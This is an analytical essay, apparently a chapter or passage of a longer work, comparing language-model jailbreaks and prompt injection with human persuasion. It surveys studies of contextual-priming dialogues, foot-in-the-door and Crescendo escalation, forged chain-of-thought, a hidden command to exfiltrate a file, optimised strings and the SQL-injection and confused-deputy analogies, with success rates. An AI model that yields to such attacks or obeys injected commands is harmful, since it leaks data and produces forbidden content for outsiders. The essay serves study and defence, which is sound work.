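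*Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) reports tests of seven open models that had only basic training. Each model completed openings such as "The student sent the". Before the opening, the model saw either nothing, a sentence that did not describe giving, or a sentence in one of the two giving forms. All seven models produced each form most often after a sentence in that form, even when the two sentences were about unrelated things. The effect was generally larger when the second sentence began with someone mentioned in the first. Completions that reused the form also tended to reuse more words from the first sentence. Pucci and colleagues did not test people on the same sentences, so they could not compare the size of the effect in models and people. They cite earlier evidence that models may be more sensitive than people to repeated words.

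A program that predicts text from context should show some effect of this kind. People repeat sentence forms when they speak and write, so a model that learns from their writing should learn to predict the repetition. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) treats structural priming as a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, here the first sentence, without further training.

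For sentence forms, the response claim is well supported, but the mechanism claim is less certain. On one account of human priming, each sentence a person hears slightly adjusts their expectations about language, and the adjustment outlasts the sentence. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the effect depends on the earlier text still being in its context. Structural priming is also weak evidence about jailbreaks. Models are trained to avoid forbidden answers, but they had no trained tendency to avoid either way of describing a gift, because both are acceptable.

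### What attack papers call priming

Attack papers use "priming" more loosely than psychologists do. Zeng and colleagues include it in their list of 40 persuasion techniques as a way of rewording a single message, which is closest to social priming. Other researchers use the term when an attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and leaves the model to continue, which has little in common with social priming. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. If so, the attacker's opening may replace the words in which the model would have refused.

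In a third use, the attacker invents a whole conversation. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual priming as "the cognitive phenomenon by which earlier stimuli bias later judgments". Their software wrote dialogues that ended in a forbidden request and sent each whole dialogue to the target model in one go. Another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 5, and the software used the more successful dialogues as examples for writing new ones. On each of four open models, this produced a nearly complete harmful answer for at least 45 of 50 requests.

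Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Response Attack, as the closest to theirs. In it, a separate model writes a mildly harmful answer, which the attacker inserts before the final request. The Response Attack paper found that safety training can protect a model better against harmful requests than against unsafe text already in the conversation.

These invented conversations are unlike priming as psychologists study it. A social prime is supposed to be incidental, while the invented dialogue is about the forbidden subject and leads directly to the request. The dialogue is more like giving an accountant ten completed tax forms and a blank eleventh, because the completed forms openly show what to do.

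The success rates don't show how much the invented earlier turns contributed, because the software varied the story, wording and dialogue together and kept what worked. A better test would give the model the same background information with and without the invented answers. The 40 dialogues that worked best against one OpenAI open model, reused unchanged, succeeded 70 per cent of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of these models predict text from context, so differences in safety training or filters probably explain much of the gap. The dialogues may also have suited some models better than others.

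### The foot in the door

Commitment has a longer history as a sales technique called the foot in the door. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on it. In the first, they telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing the products in it. About 53 per cent of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22 per cent of those who had received no earlier call. Of the women who had heard about the survey but not been asked the questions, 28 per cent agreed, so familiarity alone explained little of the increase.

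In the second experiment, some residents received a small request, such as displaying a little sign about safe driving or signing a petition to keep California beautiful. About two weeks later, a different person asked them, along with residents who had received no earlier request, to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in front of their house. Of those with no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those asked to display the little sign and nearly half of those asked to sign the petition, even though it concerned a different subject.

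The best-known explanation is self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has agreed to a small request may start to see themselves as someone who helps with such things, and then act accordingly. This could explain why signing a petition about litter made people more willing to help a stranger with road safety. This explanation requires people to recognise the earlier act as their own and to have a self-image that it can change.

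The human evidence is less clear than this explanation suggests. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out that the 1966 paper reported the effect for everyone who received the small request, whether or not they had agreed to it, so its figures do not show that agreeing was necessary. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, later studies have never found an effect as large, and meta-analyses usually find a small one. In the paper's own 2003 repeat of the original experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. The effect still has much better support than social priming.

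### Commitment or precedent

The attack paper *Foot In The Door* (2024) applies self-perception theory directly to language models. Meincke and colleagues also explain commitment in human terms, as an effort to be consistent. In their main study, compliance with the forbidden request rose from 47 to 83 per cent when it followed a milder question about a related substance and the answer to that question.

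This is a large effect, but the control was weaker than for the other principles. The researchers compared the sister's request with a stranger's, but the published control for commitment was the forbidden request alone, with no earlier exchange. The 36-point increase may come from having any earlier exchange, from the chemistry in the first answer, from the example of a detailed reply, or from the model appearing to have given that reply. Jordan describes the treatment as "scripted prior compliance". If the researchers supplied the first answer themselves, the model had made no commitment, and the text alone was enough to produce the increase.

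A simpler explanation is that the first answer sets a precedent. The earlier text already contains a question of this kind followed by a full reply, so the model is more likely to answer the next one fully, much as a sentence structure is more likely to appear again after it has been used once. This explanation doesn't assume that the model has a self-image or wants to be consistent.

If precedent is the cause, an earlier refusal should make another refusal more likely. Jordan cites a study of multi-turn attacks in which the success rate fell from 54.7 to 6.6 per cent when the model's first response was a refusal. But the researchers did not assign refusals at random, so the conversations that began with one may simply have contained requests the model was less willing to answer.

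### After a harmless question or a refusal

Jordan's own experiment controlled the earlier exchange to test the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. In the original 1975 experiment on people, the technique raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7 to 50 per cent. Jordan's smaller requests were 60 questions, each seeking one critical opinion about a class of institutions. The large request was to rank every member of the class, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. In another condition, the model first answered a neutral factual question about the same class. Each figure in the table comes from 600 conversations.

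| Model | Asked directly (%) | After answering a factual question (%) | After the large request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
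| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

Answering a factual question first lowered compliance on all nine models. This counts against the idea that a model becomes more cooperative after cooperating once, since even a petition on a different subject increased people's later compliance in Freedman and Fraser's study. It also rules out the simplest version of the precedent explanation, in which any answer makes another answer more likely. The result is still consistent with a narrower version, in which the model continues in the manner of its first reply. That reply was neutral and factual, so a model that continued in the same manner would avoid giving a critical opinion.

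The effect of an earlier refusal is harder to explain. After refusing the large request, four of the Claude models complied more often with the smaller one, while Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied less often. The other two hardly changed. Jordan also tested the effect of refusing a request on an unrelated topic. This lowered compliance significantly on five models, as expected if refusing sets a precedent, but raised it by 16.8 percentage points on Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5. Jordan suggests that for these two models, rejecting an extreme request may make a modest one look reasonable by contrast.

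Every model complied more after refusing the related request than after refusing the unrelated one. Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy stated in its previous turn. Refusing to declare a ranking objectively correct is compatible with giving a hedged opinion, but refusing to write a set of instructions also rules out writing a shorter set. This kind of consistency depends on what the refusal said rather than on the model's self-image. Jordan inferred this from the answers alone and offers it only as a plausible explanation.

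The technique produced no significant gain on requests that the models had refused in public safety tests. What the user asked for mattered far more here than the earlier text. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 every time.

### Whose answer was it?

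Commitment and precedent make different predictions when the earlier answer belongs to someone else. An experimenter could take one mild question and its answer and put the same forbidden request after them in several versions:

- The answer appears under the assistant's tag, as the model's own.
- The same answer appears in the user's message, which attributes it to another AI system.
- The same answer appears in the user's message, which attributes it to a person.
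- A harmless exchange of equal length, on another subject, replaces the question and answer.

If commitment is the cause, only the model's own answer should raise compliance, whereas if precedent is the cause, all three copies should raise it. Suppose compliance was 47 per cent after the harmless exchange, 83 per cent after the model's own answer and 80 per cent after someone else's. The fact that the answer was the model's own would then account for only 3 of the 36 percentage points.

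Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, made a similar comparison with factual questions. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final answer, often after reporting advice from a fictitious second AI system. The model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first choice was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When they told the model that the first choice came from a different model, the difference disappeared, with rates of 31.3 per cent when the choice was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible.

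In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers, so it was not simply copying the earlier answer. They conclude that the model has a drive for self-consistency. This is the best evidence for something like commitment, because an answer from someone else had no such effect.

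But choosing which latitude is correct is different from deciding whether to answer at all, and refusal training did not discourage either latitude. The effect of ownership can also be explained without a self-image. An assistant may seldom contradict itself without a reason in the conversations that models learn from, so a model could learn to keep the assistant's statements consistent. The tendency was not very strong either, since the model abandoned its visible answer 39.2 per cent of the time when the supposed other AI disagreed.

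### Escalation over many turns

Many attacks take more than two steps. Crescendo, one of the best known, starts with innocuous questions and uses the model's own replies to move gradually towards a forbidden answer. Jordan cites studies in which escalating attacks succeeded 84 to 94 per cent of the time on average. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks for testing models, found that the advantage of these attacks over single messages grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single messages worked worst, the success rate was up to 44.8 percentage points higher with six turns. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a different system wrote the single messages and the collection grouped conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed.

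*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) examined what happens inside a model during such a conversation. The study used two versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, one of which had received extra safety training called circuit breakers. This training disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers. In earlier tests, it had reduced the success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8 per cent on average. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time.

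The researchers trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the model was processing a harmful or a harmless answer. On new single-message examples, the classifier was right more than 99 per cent of the time. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and kept each final answer fixed while varying how many of the preceding turns the model received. With more turns, the classifier generally labelled less of the same answer as harmful. In most cases, adding one earlier turn was enough to reduce that share sharply.

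Next, the researchers put the whole conversation history into a single user message, without the tags that marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. Preventing the earlier replies from influencing the final answer increased the share labelled harmful in some conversations but made much less difference in others, where the user's questions may have mattered more.

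These results favour precedent, or context more generally, over commitment, since marking the replies as the model's own made almost no difference. But they come from only five conversations and two versions of one small model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the classifier might be detecting some other difference between long conversations and the single messages it was trained on. Even with the tag removed, the replies may still have looked like the assistant's side of a conversation, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told the model outright that the answer was not its own. Neither study combined forbidden requests with an explicit statement that someone else had written the earlier replies.

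A person resisting the foot-in-the-door technique can try to judge each request as if it were the first, but cannot forget having agreed to the earlier ones. Software can come closer to a fresh judgement by using a separate filter that checks the final answer without seeing the conversation that led to it. The classifier's results suggest that this could help, since the same answers usually looked more harmful to it when it saw less of the conversation. Checking the user's last question this way would be less useful, because that question may make sense only in light of earlier ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend developing defences that cover whole conversations as well as single messages.

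## Role confusion, and attacks that would not work on people

The attack that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied generally still worked after they removed the tags that marked the model's earlier replies as its own. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer who is speaking mainly from how a text sounds and only weakly from its role tag, which would explain this finding. They call the resulting errors role confusion. For example, a command hidden in a web page arrives under the tool tag, but if it sounds like something a user would type, the model may act on it as it would on a user's request. If they are right, an attack can succeed without giving the model a reason or putting social pressure on it.

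### How a role probe works

A model computes a long list of numbers for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier, like the one Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, that predicts some property of the text from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted a probe that would detect only the effect of a role tag. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this because tag and style nearly always go together. For example, text under the user tag tends to contain questions, so a probe could identify it by detecting questions, without learning anything about tags.

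They got around this in four steps:

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text that did not come from conversations with a chatbot.
2. They made five copies of each passage and put each copy under a different tag: system, user, assistant, tool, or the model's own reasoning.
3. They ran every copy through the model and recorded its activity at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
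4. They trained the probe to predict, from the activity at a single token, which tag that copy had.

The five copies contain the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by how the tag changes the model's activity. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that the probe could not rely on a passage's position.

The trained probe gives each token a probability for every role. A token's reasoning score is P(reasoning | h), the probability that the token is under the reasoning tag given h, the activity at that token. Ye and colleagues call this score "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the equivalent user score "Userness".

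They first tried the probe on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning passages had an average reasoning score of 85 per cent under their correct tags, 83 per cent with all the tags removed, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation under the user tag. The probe had not been trained to detect style, so the style of the reasoning must have shifted the model's activity in the same direction as the reasoning tag does.

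A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. Under the correct tag, the users' messages had user scores of 84 to almost 100 per cent. Moving them to the tool tag, where an injected command would be, lowered the scores by only 3 to 12 percentage points.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal activity. That goes further than their evidence, which supports the weaker claim that style can outweigh the tag when the two conflict. The probe measures activity only along the directions that best separated the tags on neutral text, and a model could register the tag in some other way. A second probe, trained on text of many styles under mismatched tags, would test this. Tags also affect what models do. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that changing only the role tag around a text affected whether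 models explicitly flagged an error.

### The argument mattered less than the style

Ye and colleagues tested whether role confusion could defeat refusal training. They forged text that imitated a model's own reasoning, in which the model concluded that a forbidden request was allowed, and put it in the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4 per cent of the plain requests. With the forged reasoning, they complied with about 60 per cent on average, ranging from 17 per cent for one version of GPT-5 to more than 80 per cent for three other models.

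They then gave some forgeries a plausible reason for complying and others an absurd one, such as the user having a lucky coin. The plausible reasons worked 63 per cent of the time and the absurd ones 60 per cent. In another experiment, they kept the argument but had a model rewrite it in ordinary language, without the features typical of the target's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. Replacing one characteristic phrase lowered the rate by 19 percentage points.

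A manager persuaded by an argument for a new supplier should care much more about whether the argument is good than about how it is phrased. These models were affected more by the phrasing of the forgeries than by the quality of their arguments. This is strong evidence that the forgeries did not work by persuasion in the strict sense of giving reasons that the recipient can weigh. It is weaker evidence against persuasion in the looser sense, because people also sometimes judge a message by surface cues without weighing its content.

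The experiments did not test an absurd justification in ordinary language. The plausible justification, written that way, still worked 10 per cent of the time, somewhat more often than the plain requests, so the argument may have helped a little. If an absurd justification did clearly worse, that would show that content matters once the imitation is removed.

Impersonation describes this attack better than persuasion does, since the model complied because the forged text resembled a source it normally acts on. But an impersonator usually poses as someone other than the target, whereas this text passed for the target's own reasoning. The nearest human case might be an entry in a clerk's notebook, forged in the clerk's handwriting. The clerk might trust a forged telephone number, but would probably wonder who wrote an entry saying that a customer may have the cash box because of a lucky coin.

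### Who seems to be giving the order

In a test of ordinary prompt injection, Ye and colleagues had an agent running on gpt-oss-20b summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to send a secret file to an outside address. They kept the command the same but tested 212 versions of the text around it. Some versions presented the command as the user's, some presented it as the output of a tool, and some gave no indication of its source.

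Across 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the command's user score was in the lowest group and 70 per cent when it was in the highest. Even among versions that named the same kind of source, a user score 10 points higher multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. Falsely naming the user as the source also had some effect that the probe's score did not capture.

These scores come from activity recorded before the model answers, but a score can predict an outcome without causing it. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested for causation in a Qwen model by replacing the part of its activity along a "role direction" with the same part from a different run. In the later stages of processing, this strongly changed which tool the model chose. But the two runs also differed in which tool the task required, so the replacement may have carried over more than the role.

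Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tried an adapted role probe on two newer open models, with 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs for each. They measured how often a randomly chosen injection scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The role score's results on the two models were 0.82 and 0.80 for injections that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed. This supports the link between role confusion and success. But a different measure did better on the successful injections, at 0.95 and 0.89. It tracked how far the model's attention had moved from the user's instruction to the untrusted text just before it answered.

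A detector trained to recognise injections showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection may be easy both to detect and to reject. That would fit with Opus 4.6 losing money less often when the simulated fraudster added crude commands.

However, a model can detect an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of a smaller Qwen model that examined 634 steps in which a probe had flagged an injection. In 47 per cent of them, the model noted the risk but took no defensive action. These cases do not easily fit the view of Ye and colleagues that injections succeed because the model gets the source wrong. Nor does the word "deceived" easily fit them, since a clerk who writes "this looks like a fraud" and then pays has not been fooled in the usual sense.

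### What "perceive" and "believe" stand for

Ye and colleagues use human words even for events inside the model. They write that models "perceive" roles and mistake forged reasoning for "their own thoughts", and that if an attacker states a role in plain text, the model "believes" it.

Each of these words corresponds to something in the experiments. A "thought" is text that the model generated under the reasoning tag. Saying that the model "perceives" a passage as its own thought means that the probe gave the passage a high reasoning score. On gpt-oss-20b, this score averaged 79 per cent for the forgeries, higher than the 68 per cent for the model's real reasoning, and fell to 29 per cent when the forgeries were rewritten in ordinary language. Saying that the model "believes" a false label means that the label raised the user score of the command next to it. Ye and colleagues have no separate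 score for "trust" and infer it from how often the model complied.

The user score is still better evidence of deception than a compliance rate, because it measures an internal state that a false statement can change and it predicts what the agent does next. If the score reflects a belief about who wrote the command, it should fall when the real user denies having written it, but Ye and colleagues did not test this.

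In a summary of their work, Ye and colleagues compare the model to someone who guesses a stranger's profession from dress and speech instead of checking an ID. The comparison explains why a disguise works, but it fits less well in that a person who goes by appearances usually hasn't seen the ID, whereas the role tag is already in the text the model processes.

### How far role confusion extends

Role confusion may explain some of the results on multi-turn attacks. In Ye and colleagues' tests, text in the assistant's style had an assistant score of 85 to 98 per cent even under the tool tag, which would explain why removing the tags made so little difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment. Explicit labels also changed the scores in the agent trials. This may be why naming another model as the source of an answer mattered in Kumaran and colleagues' tests.

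Role confusion explains other attacks less well. In the Wharton study, the sister's request and the stranger's both arrived as user text, so a mistake about the role tag probably doesn't explain the difference between them. Ye and colleagues themselves describe most jailbreaks as "fundamentally persuasion". They say such attacks become less effective as the request becomes more harmful, while forged reasoning does not.

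An earlier study, *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), also suggests that jailbreaks have no single cause, because different attacks exploit different features of a prompt. The study trained probes to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones, then tested them on a kind of attack left out of the training. The probes' average accuracy was typically below 70 per cent, and many did worse than guessing.

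Even impersonation doesn't cover every case of role confusion. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's activity at the start of a conversation resembled its activity for system text, however the text was tagged. The resemblance faded as the conversation went on. When they placed a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into a conversation, its system score was only about 5 per cent. The model's activity depended on where the text appeared, though nobody had imitated another role.

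The success rates are also already out of date. Forged reasoning worked on late-2025 models from several companies, and it succeeded 92 per cent of the time on GLM-4.6. But by June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist it. They think these models have learned to discount any text that resembles reasoning, including their own reasoning, without getting better at identifying where the text came from.

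### Strings and codes

Some attacks contain nothing a person could respond to. In a machine-optimised attack, software repeatedly alters a string of characters, using a model's internal calculations to estimate which changes make a compliant answer more likely. The result usually looks like gibberish. A fraudster cannot do this to a clerk, because it would require measuring the clerk's brain and running the same conversation thousands of times from the same starting point.

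Such strings can work even for people who did not create them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a jailbreaking contest whose participants lacked the time and computing power to optimise strings, but could reuse ones that earlier researchers had found to work on several models. These had the highest success rate of any category in the contest, partly because they were already known to work elsewhere. Random changes can also work. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found no significant relationship between the alterations that succeeded and the content of the request.

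Encoded text is a less extreme case because it has a meaning. The attacker writes the request in a cipher or a computer encoding that the model can process. People also pass coded notes, but usually to get them past a guard, whereas the model reading the encoded request is itself supposed to refuse it. A clerk who decoded a forbidden request would presumably refuse it as if it had arrived in plain English, but a model may not, perhaps because most of its refusal training used ordinary language. In the contest, however, encoding and other forms of disguise succeeded only 9.4 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the seven main families of attack.

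### Persuasion against model-specific methods

If models were vulnerable mainly in human ways, tactics that work on people should do better than methods designed for attacking models. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* seems to offer this comparison. The researchers gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as finding a date in an email, on copies of six popular websites. They planted text on each site urging the agent to click a button or link to an outside page, and counted a click as a success. Each planted text combined one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion with one of five methods from research on attacking models. Across six models, 948 of the 3,780 attacks (25 per cent) succeeded.

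The study reports the share of its 948 successes that involved each principle and each method. The largest share was 18.1 per cent for a principle and 24.5 per cent for a method. A tactic's share depends partly on how often the researchers used it, so these figures can't show whether methods worked better than principles. If all twelve tactics worked equally well, each of the seven principles would have a share of about 14 per cent and each of the five methods would have 20 per cent. A fairer comparison uses success rates, which can be calculated by dividing each tactic's successes by its number of runs, 540 for each principle and 756 for each method.

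| Part of the planted text | Kind | Successes | Share of all successes (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Human principle | 172 | 18.1 | 31.9 |
| Consistency | Human principle | 170 | 17.9 | 31.5 |
| Reciprocity | Human principle | 134 | 14.1 | 24.8 |
| Scarcity | Human principle | 130 | 13.7 | 24.1 |
| Authority | Human principle | 130 | 13.7 | 24.1 |
| Liking | Human principle | 113 | 11.9 | 20.9 |
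| Unity | Human principle | 99 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| Odd-looking suffix | Model method | 232 | 24.5 | 30.7 |
| Planted reasoning steps | Model method | 226 | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Repeated examples | Model method | 226 | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Role-play or story | Model method | 154 | 16.2 | 20.4 |
| Order to ignore instructions | Model method | 110 | 11.6 | 14.6 |

The apparent advantage of the model-specific methods disappears, because the best principle and the best method had nearly the same success rate, and the range within each group was also similar. But these rates can't show which kind of tactic is stronger, because every planted text contained one principle and one method, so both groups have to average 25 per cent. There were also no versions without persuasion, which would have been needed to measure what persuasion added. The odd-looking suffix is a poor stand-in for machine-optimised strings,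 because it was a fixed template that no software had tuned to a model.

Whether the page used a button or a link made a bigger difference, though that choice has no persuasive content. In a controlled comparison on three models, TRAP tested the same texts with each. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the button worked 46 per cent of the time and the link 6 per cent, and the other two models showed similar gaps. In one published trace, DeepSeek-R1 mistook the button for one that would reveal the rest of an email. A hurried person might make the same mistake, and it would have little to do with persuasion.

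In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attack prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums, altered each one in 71 ways, and tested the altered prompts on nine commercial models. About 2 per cent of attempts produced harmful content. They conclude that psychological manipulation is the "dominant threat vector", citing a success rate of 4.9 per cent for psychological techniques and 2.7 per cent for technical ones.

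Each of those two figures is the rate for the most successful technique in its category, emotional manipulation in one and a common computer encoding in the other, so the categories' average rates could be closer together or further apart. Padding the prompt with harmless text, which applies no emotional or social pressure, worked 4.4 per cent of the time. With roughly 1,800 tests per technique, the gap between padding and emotional manipulation is about nine successes and could easily be due to chance. Padding also worked more often than claiming to be an expert, a classic social engineering technique, which worked 3.4 per cent of the time.

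The pattern also depended on the model. Gasmi and colleagues state that psychological prompts worked better than technical disguises on every model, but elsewhere they report that OpenAI's models resisted psychological techniques better and had specific technical weaknesses. Prompts from GitHub, most of them technical, worked 1.8 per cent of the time on OpenAI's models and 0.9 per cent on Anthropic's. Prompts from Discord, about half of them psychological, worked 1.6 per cent of the time on OpenAI's models and 3.9 per cent on Anthropic's.

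## Injection and the confused deputy: software terms, and the defences each vocabulary suggests

Security engineers often describe attacks on language models in software terms rather than human ones. The main two, "injection" and "confused deputy", are borrowed from older kinds of software and, like the human terms, can lead a developer to the wrong defence.

### How prompt injection got its name

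Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, after Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a user's text overrode the instructions of a program built on GPT-3. He based the name on SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers had known about since the 1990s.

SQL is a language that programs use to send requests to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname. The developer has written most of the request in advance, and the software pastes whatever the customer types between two quotation marks. For a customer called Lee, the database receives this:

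`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Lee'`

It returns Lee's orders. An attacker types `x' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a name, and the request becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The quotation mark after the x ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest of the attacker's text as part of the request. Since "a" always equals "a", every order in the table meets the condition, and the attacker receives them all.

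A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the request with a placeholder where the surname will go:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the request first and receives the surname separately. It then compares the whole of the typed text with each surname on file. The attacker's text matches none of them, so the search finds nothing. Other attack text also fails, because nothing the attacker types can change the structure of the request. The method also works for an honest customer called O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken the pasted version.

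A developer can also write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Summarise this email" followed by a gap. But the software has to fill the gap before the model runs, so the model processes the instruction and the email as a single stream of tokens. No earlier stage determines which part is the instruction, and role tags only influence the model's prediction.

The task itself is another obstacle, because an assistant has to process the meaning of an email to summarise it, whereas a database can compare surnames without interpreting them. Sometimes the user also wants the assistant to do what an email asks, such as booking a room that a colleague has requested. A rule that nothing in an email may affect the assistant's actions would therefore prevent much of its work as well as the attacks.

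### Why the comparison can mislead

In a June 2025 post, collected in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison again compared prompt injection to SQL injection, tracing the problem to the fact that everything is joined together, "just like in a classic SQL injection attack". That is a fair description of the cause. Six months later, David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison "dangerous" because of what engineers infer from it about how to fix the problem.

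The argument is that defences against SQL injection enforce a distinction between instructions and data that the database already makes, whereas defences for models try to add one that the model lacks. Developers can try to detect injected commands, train the model to give its real instructions priority, or mark which text is data, but none of these methods guarantees separation. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it. The two attacks share the mixing of instructions and data (Hesse's positive analogy) but differ in whether a complete fix exists (the negative analogy).

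The NCSC article also uses the history of SQL injection as a warning. The attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached. Safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches, and David C fears a similar wave as companies build models into most of their applications. This comparison is about companies adopting a technology before securing it, so it doesn't depend on the two attacks having the same remedy.

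There is less evidence that the name itself misleads developers. David C reports conversations with security professionals who assumed prompt injection and SQL injection were alike, and Kellogg had worried that beginners would make the same mistake, but neither surveyed developers. Willison, who coined the name, wrote from the start that there was no known equivalent of the fix for SQL injection.

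### Hardy's compiler

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The older term, confused deputy, refers to a program induced to use its privileges by someone who lacks them. It comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about an incident at the computing company Tymshare.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so its operators gave it permission to write to files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

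Hardy traced the error to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had its operators' permission to record statistics and its customer's permission to save debugging output, but when it opened a file, it could not specify which permission it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Customers would supply a token instead of a file name. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a token for it, so the compiler would not need to detect suspicious requests.

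Like Hardy's compiler, an email assistant that sends a stranger the supplier list has used its privileges for someone who lacks them. But the compiler did what its programmers had written, and Tymshare's customer could change only the file it wrote to, not the kind of action it took. An injected email can change the action itself, so an assistant that was supposed to write a summary might forward a file or delete a folder instead. The customer was also entitled to give the compiler instructions, while the outsider who sends the email has no right to instruct the firm's assistant.

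David C also argues that engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but cannot stop a model from being confusable. This is reasonable as a claim about how a model processes text, but less persuasive as a claim about the damage, because Hardy's remedy relied on permissions, not on the compiler's judgement. The NCSC article recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges are reduced to that person's. Under this rule, the firm's assistant would lose access to the supplier list as soon as it opened the outsider's email, so the outsider would not get the list even if the email confused the assistant.

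However, The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Capability tokens alone would not have stopped the leak. The user is entitled to open the supplier list and to send email, so an assistant with the user's tokens has permission to do both. The harm comes from the assistant doing both at an outsider's request.

Calling a model a confused deputy still uses human language, since "confused" and "deputy" are both words for people. Hardy applied them to a compiler, which had no beliefs, and few readers would have thought it did. Like the comparison with an employee, the term is little help with jailbreaks of a chatbot without tools.

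### One email assistant, four repairs

Suppose the firm that lost its supplier list rebuilds its email assistant, which reads incoming mail, opens shared files and sends replies. The firm could describe the leak in any of four ways, and each suggests a different repair.

| Description of the leak | What went wrong | The obvious repair |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Harmful text reached the model | Filter the incoming mail |
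| Social engineering | The assistant accepted a false story | Train it to be suspicious and to check |
| Confused deputy | The assistant used the firm's access for an outsider | Cut its privileges |
| Role confusion | The assistant treated the outsider's text as its user's | Make it keep track of where text came from |

A builder can combine these defences, and large companies do. But the evidence for them differs, and some protect the company only while the model behaves well.

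### Filtering the mail

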